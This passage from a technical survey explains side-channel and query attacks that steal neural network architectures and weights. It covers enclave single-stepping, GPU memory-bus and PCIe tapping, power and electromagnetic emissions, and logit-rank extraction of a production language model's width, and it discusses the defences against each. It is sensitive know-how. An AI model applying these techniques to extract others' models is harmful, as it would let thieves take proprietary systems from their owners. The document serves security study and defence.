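Park and colleagues generated 300 random networks for training and another 100 as victims, and ran them all on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor. In both groups, each network used one of the same 24 arrangements of layers, with settings chosen at random from the same fixed lists. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the size of the input images. They tested Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime, a library from Microsoft.

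The attack found the right number of layers in every victim. Overall accuracy was the share of each victim's architecture, including layer types and settings, that the attack identified correctly.

| | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average victim | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Worst victim | 75.0% | 68.2% | 65.5% |
| Filter size | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
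| Output width and height of convolutional layers | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Padding | 96% | 88% | 83% |
| Outputs of fully connected layers | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Max-pooling size and stride | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| Average-pooling size and stride | Not reported | 88% | 83% |

The averages are probably higher than many of the figures for individual settings because they also count layer types, which the attack almost always got right. Max pooling was the hardest to recover. In Darknet, several functions depend on the size of a convolution, so an attacker can check one count against another, but max pooling runs in a single function. The tested settings also don't include where a shortcut starts, which was one of the harder problems in Cache Telepathy.

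Random victim networks that follow the same rules as the training networks are a fairly easy test. Park and colleagues also attacked two published networks, LeNet and VGG-7, which didn't fit any of the 24 arrangements. They identified every layer type in both, but got settings wrong in one convolutional and one max-pooling layer of LeNet, and got one activation function wrong in VGG-7. They later fooled LeNet with images designed using the stolen architecture.

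The victims were small. The TensorFlow Lite traces contained about 600 million measurements in total, or six million for each of the 100 victims. The single convolutional layer used earlier to explain Cache Telepathy needs 231 million multiplications. If each step took 10,000 clock cycles, timing one instruction per multiplication would take about 13 minutes on this processor, and fifty runs would take 11 hours. Software that does several multiplications with one instruction would shorten these times. An attacker who owns the server could probably wait that long for one layer, but a large network has many layers.

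### What the attacker needs

Besides controlling the operating system, the attacker must be able to run the model repeatedly and have a copy of the program inside the enclave, including the exact version of its library. Someone also has to study the library by hand to learn which loops correspond to which settings, and repeat at least part of this work when the version changes. SGX can keep a program's code secret, so an owner could make the attack harder by writing a private library, but most owners use public ones.

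The experiments covered only convolutional networks on one desktop processor. Intel has since dropped SGX from its consumer chips but still supports it on Xeon server processors, according to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025).

Park and colleagues argue that their method would also work on other protected environments, including AMD's SEV, Intel's newer TDX and Arm's TrustZone, because other researchers have already stepped through programs on them. They also argue that it would work on other types of network, such as recurrent ones, but they tested neither claim. The approach might well work elsewhere, but instruction times differ between processors, so the attacker would have to collect new training data for each one.

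### AEX-Notify

An enclave normally isn't notified when the operating system interrupts it. Constable and colleagues, several of whom work at Intel, designed a feature called AEX-Notify that lets the enclave run a short piece of its own code, called a handler, whenever it resumes. (AEX stands for asynchronous enclave exit, the kind of exit that an interrupt causes.) The handler identifies the memory the next instruction needs and loads it in advance. The instruction then runs quickly, which removes the long delay that SGX-Step relies on. Most interrupts arrive either while the handler is still running or after several instructions have run, and the attacker isn't supposed to be able to tell which.

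Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify as a defence, although they didn't test their attack against it. Intel can add the hardware part to many existing processors with an update. The enclave also needs the handler, which Intel's development kit has included since version 2.22. But Park and colleagues list seven other development frameworks that don't support it, including Gramine, Open Enclave and Fortanix EDP.

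They say that writing the handler takes expert knowledge of SGX. Constable and colleagues expected it to be easier, since other frameworks could reuse the hardest parts and add a little code to connect them. Progress has still been slow. In October 2024, dimakuv (2024), a Gramine contributor, proposed the third in a series of changes, and this one only prepared the framework for AEX-Notify.

AEX-Notify also doesn't stop every attack that counts interrupts. In *AEX-NStep*, Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) ran a second program on the enclave's core and switched off that core's caches to slow the enclave. How the two programs competed for the core showed whether an interrupt had arrived during the handler or after it. By averaging many runs, the researchers could tell which of two pieces of code contained more instructions. They needed eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts to recover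 a six-letter secret, compared with less than a second and 73 interrupts for the same attack without AEX-Notify.

An architecture stays the same between runs, so an attacker could average over many runs of a neural network too. But this method can't give an exact instruction count from a single run, and Dutly and colleagues didn't try it on neural networks. An owner can block it by refusing to use machines with hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core at the same time.

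Programmers often protect cryptographic software by removing branches that depend on secrets. Park and colleagues doubt that this would stop their attack, because their classifier recognises functions from a long series of instruction times, without relying on particular branches. The number of loop passes would still depend on the layer's size, unless the library padded all layers to the same size.

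### Weights and decision trees

Single-stepping can reveal weights as well. Spielman and colleagues counted instructions instead of timing them, and targeted the exponential function, which many activation functions use. If its input is above about 88.72, the result is too large to store, so SGX's mathematics library returns early and runs fewer instructions. The attacker increases one of the network's inputs until the instruction count drops, showing that the neuron's weighted sum has reached about 88.72. If a neuron had a single input and the count dropped when that input reached 40, the weight would be 88.72/40, or about 2.22. Real neurons have several weights and a bias (a constant added to the sum), so the attacker needs one equation for each unknown.

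They recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a small network, using 20 queries for each (about 24,000 in total). The average error was below 1%, but the largest error was over 500 times the average. Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can't freely choose their inputs, and they recovered only partial information about those layers. The attacker also needs to know the architecture, which they might learn by timing instructions first. Limiting the size of the inputs would make the attack harder.

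*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) describes how to steal decision trees, a simpler kind of model. At each node, a tree compares one feature of the input, such as a patient's age, with a threshold and takes the left or right branch. An attacker who can see these branches can change one feature at a time until the branch taken at a node changes, which shows which feature the node uses. They can then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The researchers tested this procedure separately from the enclave attacks. It copied ten trees of 17 to 469 nodes, using between 55 and 20,632 queries per tree, and each copy agreed with the original on every test input.

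Seeing the turns inside a real enclave is harder. On AMD's SEV, Sander and colleagues stepped through the victim program one instruction at a time, which somewhat supports the argument that timing attacks could work there too. On SGX, they instead read the processor's record of recent branches after the enclave had finished. This record only has room for trees up to eleven nodes deep, and six of the ten test trees were deeper. The SGX attack also depends on how the compiler translated the program. It failed on the release versions of the image-processing library OpenCV that they tested, although one of those versions was vulnerable on SEV. AEX-Notify probably wouldn't stop the SGX attack, because the attack doesn't rely on single-stepping.

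## Watching a graphics processor's memory traffic and power use

The cache and enclave attacks described so far mostly can't detect arithmetic that runs on a graphics processor. But a graphics processor's memory traffic and power use change as it works through a network, and researchers have used these changes to recover the order of a network's layers and to identify models from a list. One team copied whole networks, including the weights, by tapping the link to the graphics card.

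### Kernels and their memory traffic

The main processor sends work to the graphics processor as kernels, which are small programs that many computing units run at once on different numbers. Each layer of a network needs at least one kernel, which reads the layer's inputs and weights from the card's memory, does the arithmetic and writes the results back.

Take the convolutional layer used earlier to explain Cache Telepathy, with 64 input channels and 128 filters of 3 by 3, and suppose a ReLU and a 2 by 2 pooling step follow it. If every number had to come from memory, the three kernels would look like this:

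| Kernel | Numbers read | Numbers written | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 274,432 | 401,408 | 231 million multiplications |
| ReLU | 401,408 | 401,408 | 401,408 comparisons |
| Pooling | 401,408 | 100,352 | 301,056 comparisons |

The convolution does hundreds of times more arithmetic than the ReLU or pooling step, so it normally runs longer. The ReLU writes exactly as much data as it reads, and the pooling step writes a quarter as much.

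Real traces are messier, partly because the graphics processor's cache handles some reads, which never reach memory. Nvidia's library also has several ways to compute a convolution and selects one while the program runs. The same layer can therefore appear as different kernels at different times, so an attacker can't find the number of layers just by counting kernels.

### Reading a trace like speech

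Speech recognition software has a similar problem, because a single sound is often ambiguous. It therefore considers both which sound each moment of the recording resembles and which sequences of words are likely. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same technique to kernels.

Their attacker records up to five signals for each kernel:

- how long it ran
- how much it read from memory
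- how much it wrote
- the ratio of its input to its output, counting the previous kernel's writes as the input
- how far back in the sequence its inputs come from

A neural network converts these signals into probabilities for seven types of layer. A decoder then searches for the most likely overall sequence of layers, which lets it use the conventions that designers follow. For example, a fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolutional one, because there is little point in two weighted sums in a row. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel separately, without this context, they got 30% wrong on average, and over half wrong in the deeper networks.

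They generated 8,500 networks with random connections and layer sizes, trained the system on four fifths of them, and used the rest to check the training. The system therefore doesn't need a list of candidate architectures, and can recover the architecture of a network it has never seen, provided the network uses only the seven types of layer.

The error rate is the number of layers that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the sequence's true length. These are the results for published networks:

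| Network | Signals used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Times and volumes | 2.0% |
| VGG19 | Times and volumes | 1.7% |
| ResNet34 | Also memory addresses | 4.0% |
| ResNet101 | Also memory addresses | 6.7% |
| ResNet152 | Also memory addresses | 6.8% |
| NASNet-large | Also memory addresses | 14.4% |

In NASNet, the most complex design, about one layer in seven was wrong.

The memory addresses also show how the layers connect. During inference, a network never changes its weights or its input image, so a kernel that reads an address an earlier kernel wrote to must be using that kernel's output. The cache could hide such reads, but where branches split or join, the data usually waits so long that the cache has dropped it. In layers that add two branches together, over 98% of reads went to memory. The attacker needs to catch only some of these reads to find a connection, so shortcuts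 are easier to find this way than from the gaps in a Cache Telepathy trace.

DeepSniffer is weakest at recovering layer sizes. ReLU kernels get almost nothing from the cache, so their memory traffic gives a good estimate of how many numbers the neighbouring layers pass on. But this is only a total, and the 401,408 numbers in the example could be 128 channels of 56 by 56, 32 channels of 112 by 112, or 512 channels of 28 by 28. Hu and colleagues narrowed the options with rules about how neighbouring layers fit together, then chose at random among the remaining sizes. Cache Telepathy often recovered sizes more precisely, but DeepSniffer's approximate copies were still good enough to help design images that fool the victim model.

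### Emulated probes

DeepSniffer assumes an attacker who has physical access to the device and could use what they learn against every other device running the same model. They might infer execution times and memory traffic volumes from electromagnetic emissions, which is enough to recover a network that is a simple chain of layers. For more complex networks, they have to attach probes to the graphics card's memory bus to read the addresses, and to its link with the main processor to see when kernels start and finish. Encrypting the data wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need to read the data.

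Hu and colleagues only emulated the probes. They ran the networks on an Nvidia K40 and used the graphics processor's own performance counters, which record events such as memory reads. To test the effect of noise, they distorted the signals at random by up to 30%, and the average error rate rose from 8% to 16%. That is encouraging for an attacker, but a real probe might also make a different sort of error, by missing kernels or merging two into one.

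They also assume that the attacker doesn't know what software the victim uses, yet they trained and tested the system on networks built with the same framework, PyTorch. They observed that TensorFlow and Caffe2 schedule kernels in a similar way, but the error rates they report are for PyTorch.

An attacker who only wants to recognise a published network needs much less information. In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) used three features of GPU kernels, averaged over 50 runs, to distinguish all 36 of PyTorch's image architectures without error.

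### Taking turns on one processor

Leaky DNN, another attack from 2020, needs no physical access. The attacker rents a virtual machine that shares a graphics processor with the victim's. The two programs take turns, and each switch causes a delay that depends partly on what the victim was doing. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack recovered the victim's architecture and layer dimensions from these delays.

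Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the Leaky DNN attackers took their measurements using performance counters, which Nvidia had already restricted to privileged users after an earlier attack. The attackers got around the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. They targeted a simple fully connected network, ZFNet and VGG16 while each was being trained.

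Kim and colleagues' own attack uses timing instead of the counters. They found that the Nvidia processors they tested let a program run for only about 2 milliseconds before another gets a turn. The attacker repeatedly runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds on its own, so the victim always gets one turn in the middle. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds in total, and switching accounts for 0.2, the victim's turn lasted 0.5.

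The attacker used a series of these measurements to identify which of 20 known image networks the victim was training. The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 94.4% across three graphics processors. On one of them, the score fell to about 86% when other programs were running, and to 50% in the worst case, when the number of other programs had changed since the attacker collected the training data.

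This result is weaker than Leaky DNN's in one respect, because the attacker only picks a model from a list. But the attack works with ordinary user rights and current drivers. Providers can block it with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of some Nvidia server chips that divides the processor into separate parts, so that customers don't take turns using it.

### Tapping the link to the graphics card

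The main processor and the graphics card communicate over a link called PCIe. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, connected a commercial protocol analyser to this link and recovered complete networks. They considered a company that licenses its model to customers inside a device. Even if the device's software is well protected, the customer owns the machine and can open it.

Everything the graphics processor needs crosses the link, including the kernels' code, the commands that start them and the weights. This is only loosely a side channel, because the attacker reads the model itself rather than a by-product of running it. Interpreting the traffic is the hard part, because Nvidia doesn't document the format, packets arrive out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them are useful.

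Zhu and colleagues began by running networks they already knew. They built a database that matches each kernel's code to a type of layer and lists where settings such as filter size appear in a command. They then recorded the victim processing a single image. Each command contains the memory addresses of a kernel's inputs and outputs, which show how the layers connect. They found the weights by tracing the addresses back to the transfers that filled them.

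The attack reconstructed three small image networks, the largest with 15 million weights, on three Nvidia cards. Each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. The only missing layers were dropout layers, which do nothing during inference. The attack also doesn't recover training settings such as the learning rate.

The analyser's storage limited the size of model it could capture. It could store 4 gigabytes in each direction, and a version of VGG16 of about 500 megabytes generated slightly more traffic than it could hold. Zhu and colleagues expected an analyser with more storage to solve this. With a large language model, the attacker also has to be recording when the service starts, because the weights cross the link once and then stay in the card's memory.

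Encryption is the obvious defence, but Zhu and colleagues noted that ordinary graphics cards couldn't do it. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can, in a mode called confidential computing. In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put the extra delay at roughly 10% to 20% and say that most inference runs without this mode.

### Power and temperature readings

Any user of an Nvidia graphics processor can normally check its power use and temperature with a standard command. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers. They took only seven readings a second, far too few to see individual kernels.

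Transformers for translation have an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. The decoder has more text to process with each token, so power use rises in steps. On a laptop graphics processor, a small transformer drew about 6 watts during encoding and up to 20 during decoding. Transformers with more layers showed more steps and drew more power. A convolutional network stayed at about 27.5 watts, with no visible pattern.

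For the main tests, they used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre processor, and recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model as it handled a stream of inputs. They trained classifiers on 80% of the traces. The target models were eight public language models and eight public image transformers, with each group drawn from four families.

| What the classifier predicts | Options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
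| Family of a language model | 4 | 89% |
| Number of attention heads, within the T5 family | 4 | 100% |
| Number of layers, within Meta's language models | 2 | 100% |
| Family of an image transformer | 4 | 84.75% |
| Number of attention heads, within an image family | 2 or 3 | 100% |

(Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that relate each token to the others.)

The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because once the attacker knows that a model is a T5, predicting the number of heads means choosing among four known models. The family scores are also less impressive, because four of the eight language models were T5s, so always guessing T5 would be right half the time.

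Energon can't identify an architecture it wasn't trained on. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they trained their classifiers to detect known patterns, and argue that the most popular public transformers share a small set of designs. If a company built a T5 with 20 heads, the classifier would still output 8, 12, 16 or 32. They also trained and tested the classifiers on separate recordings of the same models, so the results don't show whether the method could estimate the size of a new model. All the language models they tested had an encoder and a decoder, while most chatbots have only a decoder.

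The attack needs little access. The sensors measure the whole physical chip, so Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a customer could read a neighbour's power use even when MIG separates them. They imitated such neighbours by running other programs alongside the victim. With one other program running, they still identified the family of a language model 89.25% of the time, and accuracy fell only slightly with more.

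Nvidia replied that providers should disable these readings for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. That would stop the attack as described, but it would also make it harder for customers to monitor their own work.

### Disguising the network

One way to hide the memory traffic itself is to encrypt the addresses, so that an observer can't tell when a program returns to the same data, but Hu and colleagues report that this can require up to ten times the memory bandwidth. Adding random fake traffic has less overhead but does little, judging by how well DeepSniffer coped with noise. Hu's team thinks fake reads of recently written data might work better, because an observer would infer connections that don't exist.

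Alternatively, a defender can let the attacker observe everything but change the network being observed. The owner can often change a network's architecture without changing its outputs, for example by adding filters to a layer and having the next layer multiply their outputs by zero. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) combined several changes of this kind, including splitting layers into branches, widening them and merging operations. It disguised ResNet-18 as an architecture that differed by 44 layers, while slowing the network by only 2%. In another test with a 2% slowdown, it made a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93.

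The disguised network may be worth stealing too. It gives the same answers as the original, so its architecture can do the same job. A thief who copies the architecture and trains it from scratch doesn't know that some filters are supposed to be useless, and training could make them useful. The copy might also run only 2% slower than the original. A disguise like this hides which network the owner started from better than it protects the value of the design.

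*ObfuNAS* (2022) disguises a network's architecture with changes chosen from seven kinds, all of which preserve the network's answers but could make the disguised architecture harder to train. It looks for the best combination for each victim network with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. Making the architecture harder to train is a more sensible goal than making it look as different as possible, because a thief who trains a bad architecture gets a bad model.

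In CloakLM (June 2026), Jain and colleagues try to protect a model's weights but not its architecture, which they assume the attacker already knows because earlier attacks have so often recovered it. Their software loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across the graphics card's memory and fills the PCIe link's idle capacity with meaningless transfers, without changing the network's computations.

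They tested the defence against an emulation of Hermes, using transfers recorded in software instead of by a physical probe. Shuffling the layers was enough to cut the accuracy of a stolen two-class image model from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing. They also tested an attacker who copies the graphics card's entire memory and tries to put the pieces in order. This attacker rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when the defence was on.

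Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown once the model was running. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Rearranging the memory took about 1.5 seconds per graphics processor. An owner can do this once at the start or repeat it for more protection.

Both attackers in these tests relied on the weights being in a predictable order. An attacker who knew about CloakLM might look for patterns in the weights to work out which pieces belong together, and Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may eventually find a way around it. CloakLM also isn't designed to stop attacks that use power readings or delays from switching between programs, so a model's owner would still need another defence against Energon or Leaky DNN.

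## Picking up electromagnetic emissions from a chip

A provider can switch off a graphics processor's power readings, but the current in the chip still produces electromagnetic fields that someone nearby can measure. Researchers have used these fields to recover model architectures from microcontrollers, graphics cards and one of Google's AI chips. Most held a probe within millimetres of the hardware, but an attack published in 2026 works from several metres away.

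### Why layers show up in the signal

A transistor draws a small pulse of current when it switches. Any current produces a magnetic field, and a changing current also gives off electromagnetic waves. A chip's total current rises and falls with the work it is doing, so its emissions do too.

The magnetic field close to a chip gives a clean signal but fades quickly with distance. The radio waves travel much further but are harder to separate from noise. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, use a standard formula for the distance at which the far field begins, where only the waves matter:

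R = 2D² / λ

Here D is the size of the source and λ is the wavelength. The chip in Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card is 2.5 centimetres across and runs at 2,565 megahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 12 centimetres. The boundary is therefore about one centimetre from the chip, or further if other parts of the card are radiating.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) why a recording divides into segments. A graphics processor has to finish each step of a network, such as a convolution or a ReLU, before it starts the next. Parts of the chip sit idle during the changeover, so the signal drops sharply. A convolution requires far more computation than the ReLU after it, so its segment is much longer. Maia and colleagues found that the signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not noticeably on the data's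 values.

### Counting neurons on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers, the small processors in many household devices, do roughly one thing at a time, which makes their emissions easy to read. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) stole neural networks from two microcontrollers. The 2018 preprint, *CSI Neural Network*, describes how they cut open a chip's package, held a probe just above it and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope.

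Their largest network had three hidden layers, with six, five and five neurons. In a recording, a neuron's multiplications look so different from its activation function that the researchers could count the neurons by eye. They identified the activation function by how long it took. These are the times on the simpler chip, in microseconds:

| Activation function | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
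| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 185 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 189 | 222 |
| Softmax | 724 | 814 | 877 |

Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages, but their times vary with the input in different ways.

It was harder to see where one layer ended and the next began, because neurons in every layer look alike. The researchers solved this with the same method they used to steal the weights. The attacker sends known inputs, guesses a weight and multiplies each input by it. These chips emit a stronger signal when they handle a number with more 1s in binary. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 5, a weight of 5 gives the products 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three 1s. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four. If the second input produces the strongest signal, 5 is the better guess. Real recordings are noisy, so the attacker repeats this many times and picks the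 weight whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

To work out which layer a neuron is in, the attacker searches for its weights twice, first assuming that it receives the network's inputs and then that it receives the outputs of earlier neurons. The correct assumption gives a higher correlation.

### Testing 5,528 candidates per layer

Chips designed for neural networks do many multiplications at once, so nobody can count their neurons by eye. Google's Edge TPU, which runs networks on small devices, is one of these, and Google keeps its internal design secret. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered architectures from it by trial and error. They took the fan and heat sink off a development board, scanned the chip in a 10 by 10 grid and left the probe where the signal was strongest. Like GANRED's cache attack, theirs then works through the network one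 layer at a time:

1. The attacker records the victim model running once.
2. They load a network with one possible first layer onto the board, record it, and repeat this for all 5,528 candidates.
3. They slide each recording along the victim's and calculate the correlation at every position. The best match gives the layer's type and settings, and also shows where the layer starts.
4. They keep that layer, try every candidate for the second layer, and continue until they reach the end of the victim's trace.

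Of the candidates, 5,000 are fully connected layers, each with up to 1,000 outputs and one of five activation functions. The rest are convolutional and pooling layers.

The order matters because earlier layers determine how much data each later layer receives. For example, the same pooling layer leaves quite different traces after a convolution with 8 filters than after one with 32. For two layers, a classifier trained in advance would have to learn roughly 31 million combinations, whereas this search needs only 11,056 recordings.

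Kurian and colleagues tested 18 public networks with 28 to 242 layers. They recovered 99.91% of the settings on average, and every setting in 14 of the networks. The errors were small, such as 963 outputs instead of 965 in one fully connected layer. Each layer took about three hours, most of it spent recording the candidates. At that rate, the smallest network would take three and a half days and the largest about a month.

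The 99.91% figure doesn't cover how the layers connect. A recording shows when the network adds two layers' outputs, but it doesn't identify both layers. Kurian and colleagues could find the source by setting an earlier layer's weights to zero and checking whether the addition's signal weakened. This method failed for networks that place outputs side by side instead of adding them. For the main tests, they assumed the attacker would guess the connections correctly.

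The attack requires a lot of control over the device. The attacker must be able to load models onto the board and, to trace the connections, change the victim's weights. Someone with that much control might be able to copy the model directly. Kurian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disable layers by causing hardware faults instead of changing the weights, but they didn't try this. They also recorded the victim and the candidates on the same board, so their results don't show how well the attack would work if the candidates were recorded on a second board of the same type.

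### A $3 sensor on a power cable

The current a graphics card draws also produces a magnetic field around its power cable. Maia and colleagues measured this field with a $3 sensor a few millimetres from the cable, taking 47,000 readings a second. They needed only one recording of the victim.

Their system first labels each reading with the step that was running, using the readings before and after it as context. It then estimates each layer's settings from the length and shape of its segment and the one that follows. These estimates can contradict each other, so the system finally looks for the consistent set of whole numbers closest to them. If it estimates 62 output channels for one layer and 66 input channels for the next, it changes both to 64, because the two numbers must be equal.

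The researchers trained the system on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. On one Nvidia card, it labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly. This figure overstates how well it worked, because convolutions take so long that they account for three quarters of the readings. The system was much less reliable for short or rare steps such as sigmoid and average pooling. It still recovered the exact sequence of steps in 40 of the 64 networks. On average, the number of corrections a recovered sequence needed was about 12% of the number of steps.

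A single image leaves much of the graphics processor idle and gives a poor signal, so the attacker sends a large batch at once, typically 64 to 96 images for networks that classify large photographs. The method doesn't handle networks with complicated branches.

### Recording through a wall

An attacker normally has to open the computer to reach the power cable. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) presents ModelSpy, which instead picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver and antenna that fit in a backpack.

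The leak works like AM radio. Some parts of a graphics card, such as its memory clock, constantly give off radio waves. The strength of these waves changes as the network reads and writes memory:

received signal = carrier wave × memory activity

The receiver removes the carrier wave, which leaves a noisy record of the memory activity. ModelSpy records at 5 gigahertz, just below a band that Wi-Fi uses. It filters out sudden spikes, smooths the signal and passes it to a transformer, which labels each ten-thousandth of a second with a layer type. The transformer can use the whole recording as context, which helps when part of it is unclear. Separate small networks estimate the layer settings.

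Training ModelSpy takes many labelled examples, and radio recordings are hard to label because the receiver and the graphics processor use different clocks. Xiao and colleagues therefore did most of the training on memory activity that Nvidia's own software had logged for 2,300 networks, then finished with radio recordings of 260 more. Without the first stage, ModelSpy would have labelled 92.5% of the time steps correctly instead of 97.6%.

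The 97.6% comes from tests on 260 new networks, with the antenna normally one metre from the computer. The networks had between 2 and 152 layers and included variants of VGG, ResNet and BERT. They ran on five Nvidia gaming cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. ModelSpy also got 94.0% of the layer settings right.

As with the power cable, the headline figure is based on time, so a mistake in a very short layer hardly affects it. The average error was 14% when measured by the corrections needed to the sequence of layers, and the error for ResNet-101 was 20%. The method of Maia and colleagues had an error of 49% on the same radio recordings.

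Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions with the RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Time steps correct | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Concrete wall | Over 90% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Seven metres away | 42.3% | Not stated |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router two metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

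They put the working range at six metres. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than ten.

### Matching the victim's hardware

Both attacks on graphics cards work best if the attacker trains on the same model of card as the victim's, though it doesn't have to be the same physical card. When Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080 and attacked another in a different computer, they labelled 94.5% of the readings correctly. ModelSpy's accuracy averaged between 86% and 92% when the two cards were different models from the same generation, and about 71% when they were from different generations.

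The victim's software framework also affects accuracy. When trained only on PyTorch networks, ModelSpy correctly labelled 67% of the time steps in TensorFlow networks. Training on both frameworks raised this to 95%, so an attacker who doesn't know which framework the victim uses can train on several.

It is less clear how well ModelSpy would work against a commercial service. Its attacker doesn't need to know the batch size, but the smallest batch in the tests was 64, and a service that handles one query at a time might give a much weaker signal. Large language models also often run on several graphics processors. A sensor on a power cable can pick out one card if the cables are more than 7 millimetres apart, but an antenna across the room receives all the signals together. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas in future work. They show that a recording of Llama has a visible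 pattern, but they don't reconstruct its architecture.

### Why weights are harder to hear than layers

Horvath and colleagues looked for a language model's weights in the radio emissions of the GPU running it. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, and the GPU was an RTX 4090. The antenna was 25 centimetres from the chip in some tests and a metre away, behind glass, in others. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, because the model runs through all its layers once per token.

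The weights were much harder to detect. In each of three tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. Using two million recordings from a metre away, the attack ranked the correct value first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers call the attack a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

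ModelSpy can recover most of an architecture from a single recording taken from further away. The two results are compatible because a layer changes the activity of the whole chip for as long as it runs, whereas a different value for one weight changes only a few bits among thousands of simultaneous calculations.

An attacker can find such a small effect only by combining many recordings. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 22, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of recordings. They also had to use the weaker signal from the card's processor cores, which they expected to carry more information about the weights than the much stronger signal from its memory.

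Weights are easier to recover with a probe right above the chip. Horvath and colleagues used one to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on an Nvidia Jetson board, but they had to choose the network's inputs.

### Shielding, noise and shuffling

Metal shielding would stop the far-field leak, according to Horvath and colleagues. It is much less useful when the attacker has the device, because they can open it and put a probe inside.

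An owner can also drown out the signal. In tests by Maia and colleagues, the power-cable attack's accuracy fell below 50% when other programs used 45% to 50% of the graphics processor, but lighter background work had little effect. Running a second workload to hide the first uses more power and can slow down the model. The owner could transmit radio noise instead, but ModelSpy's signal is detectable anywhere from 5 to 6 gigahertz, so jamming it would also disrupt Wi-Fi.

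The owner can also add steps whose results the network never uses. Maia and colleagues' system still labelled these steps correctly, but it couldn't tell that they were useless, so it reconstructed the wrong network. Each extra step slows inference. For the Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations at different places in each run so that the candidate recordings wouldn't line up with the victim's, but they didn't test this.

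To protect weights, the CSI NN preprint suggests doing a layer's multiplications in a random order each time, so that the attacker doesn't know which one they are measuring. *BlackJack* (2023) does this shuffling in hardware. The original attack produced copies whose accuracy was less than one percentage point below the victim's. With shuffling, one network using the stolen weights had an accuracy of just 11.7%. But shuffling doesn't change the number of multiplications in a layer, so the time the layer takes could still reveal its size.

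## Finding a language model's width from its output probabilities

In early 2024, some services returned output probabilities that let someone with only query access calculate a language model's exact hidden dimension, without measuring its power use or radio emissions. The hidden dimension, or width, is the length of the internal vector the model computes for each token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported this. Unlike a metamodel, the method needs no training and no candidate set, because it relies on a basic fact about matrices.

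### Many logits from a few numbers

A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give one logit per token.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its 32,000 logits are all computed from 4,096 numbers and can't vary independently.

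Take a tiny model with five tokens and a width of 2, whose last layer has these weights:

| Token | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |

The hidden vector (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2, 1), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt with the hidden vector (2, 3) gives (2, 3, 5, 7, −1), which is twice the first set of logits plus three times the second. The logits for every other prompt are also a combination of the first two sets. An attacker who sees only the logits would notice this and conclude that the width is 2.

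The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that remain after removing any that are combinations of the others. Carlini and colleagues put the logits from *n* prompts into the columns of a matrix Q and the hidden vectors into the columns of a matrix H. Then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ h

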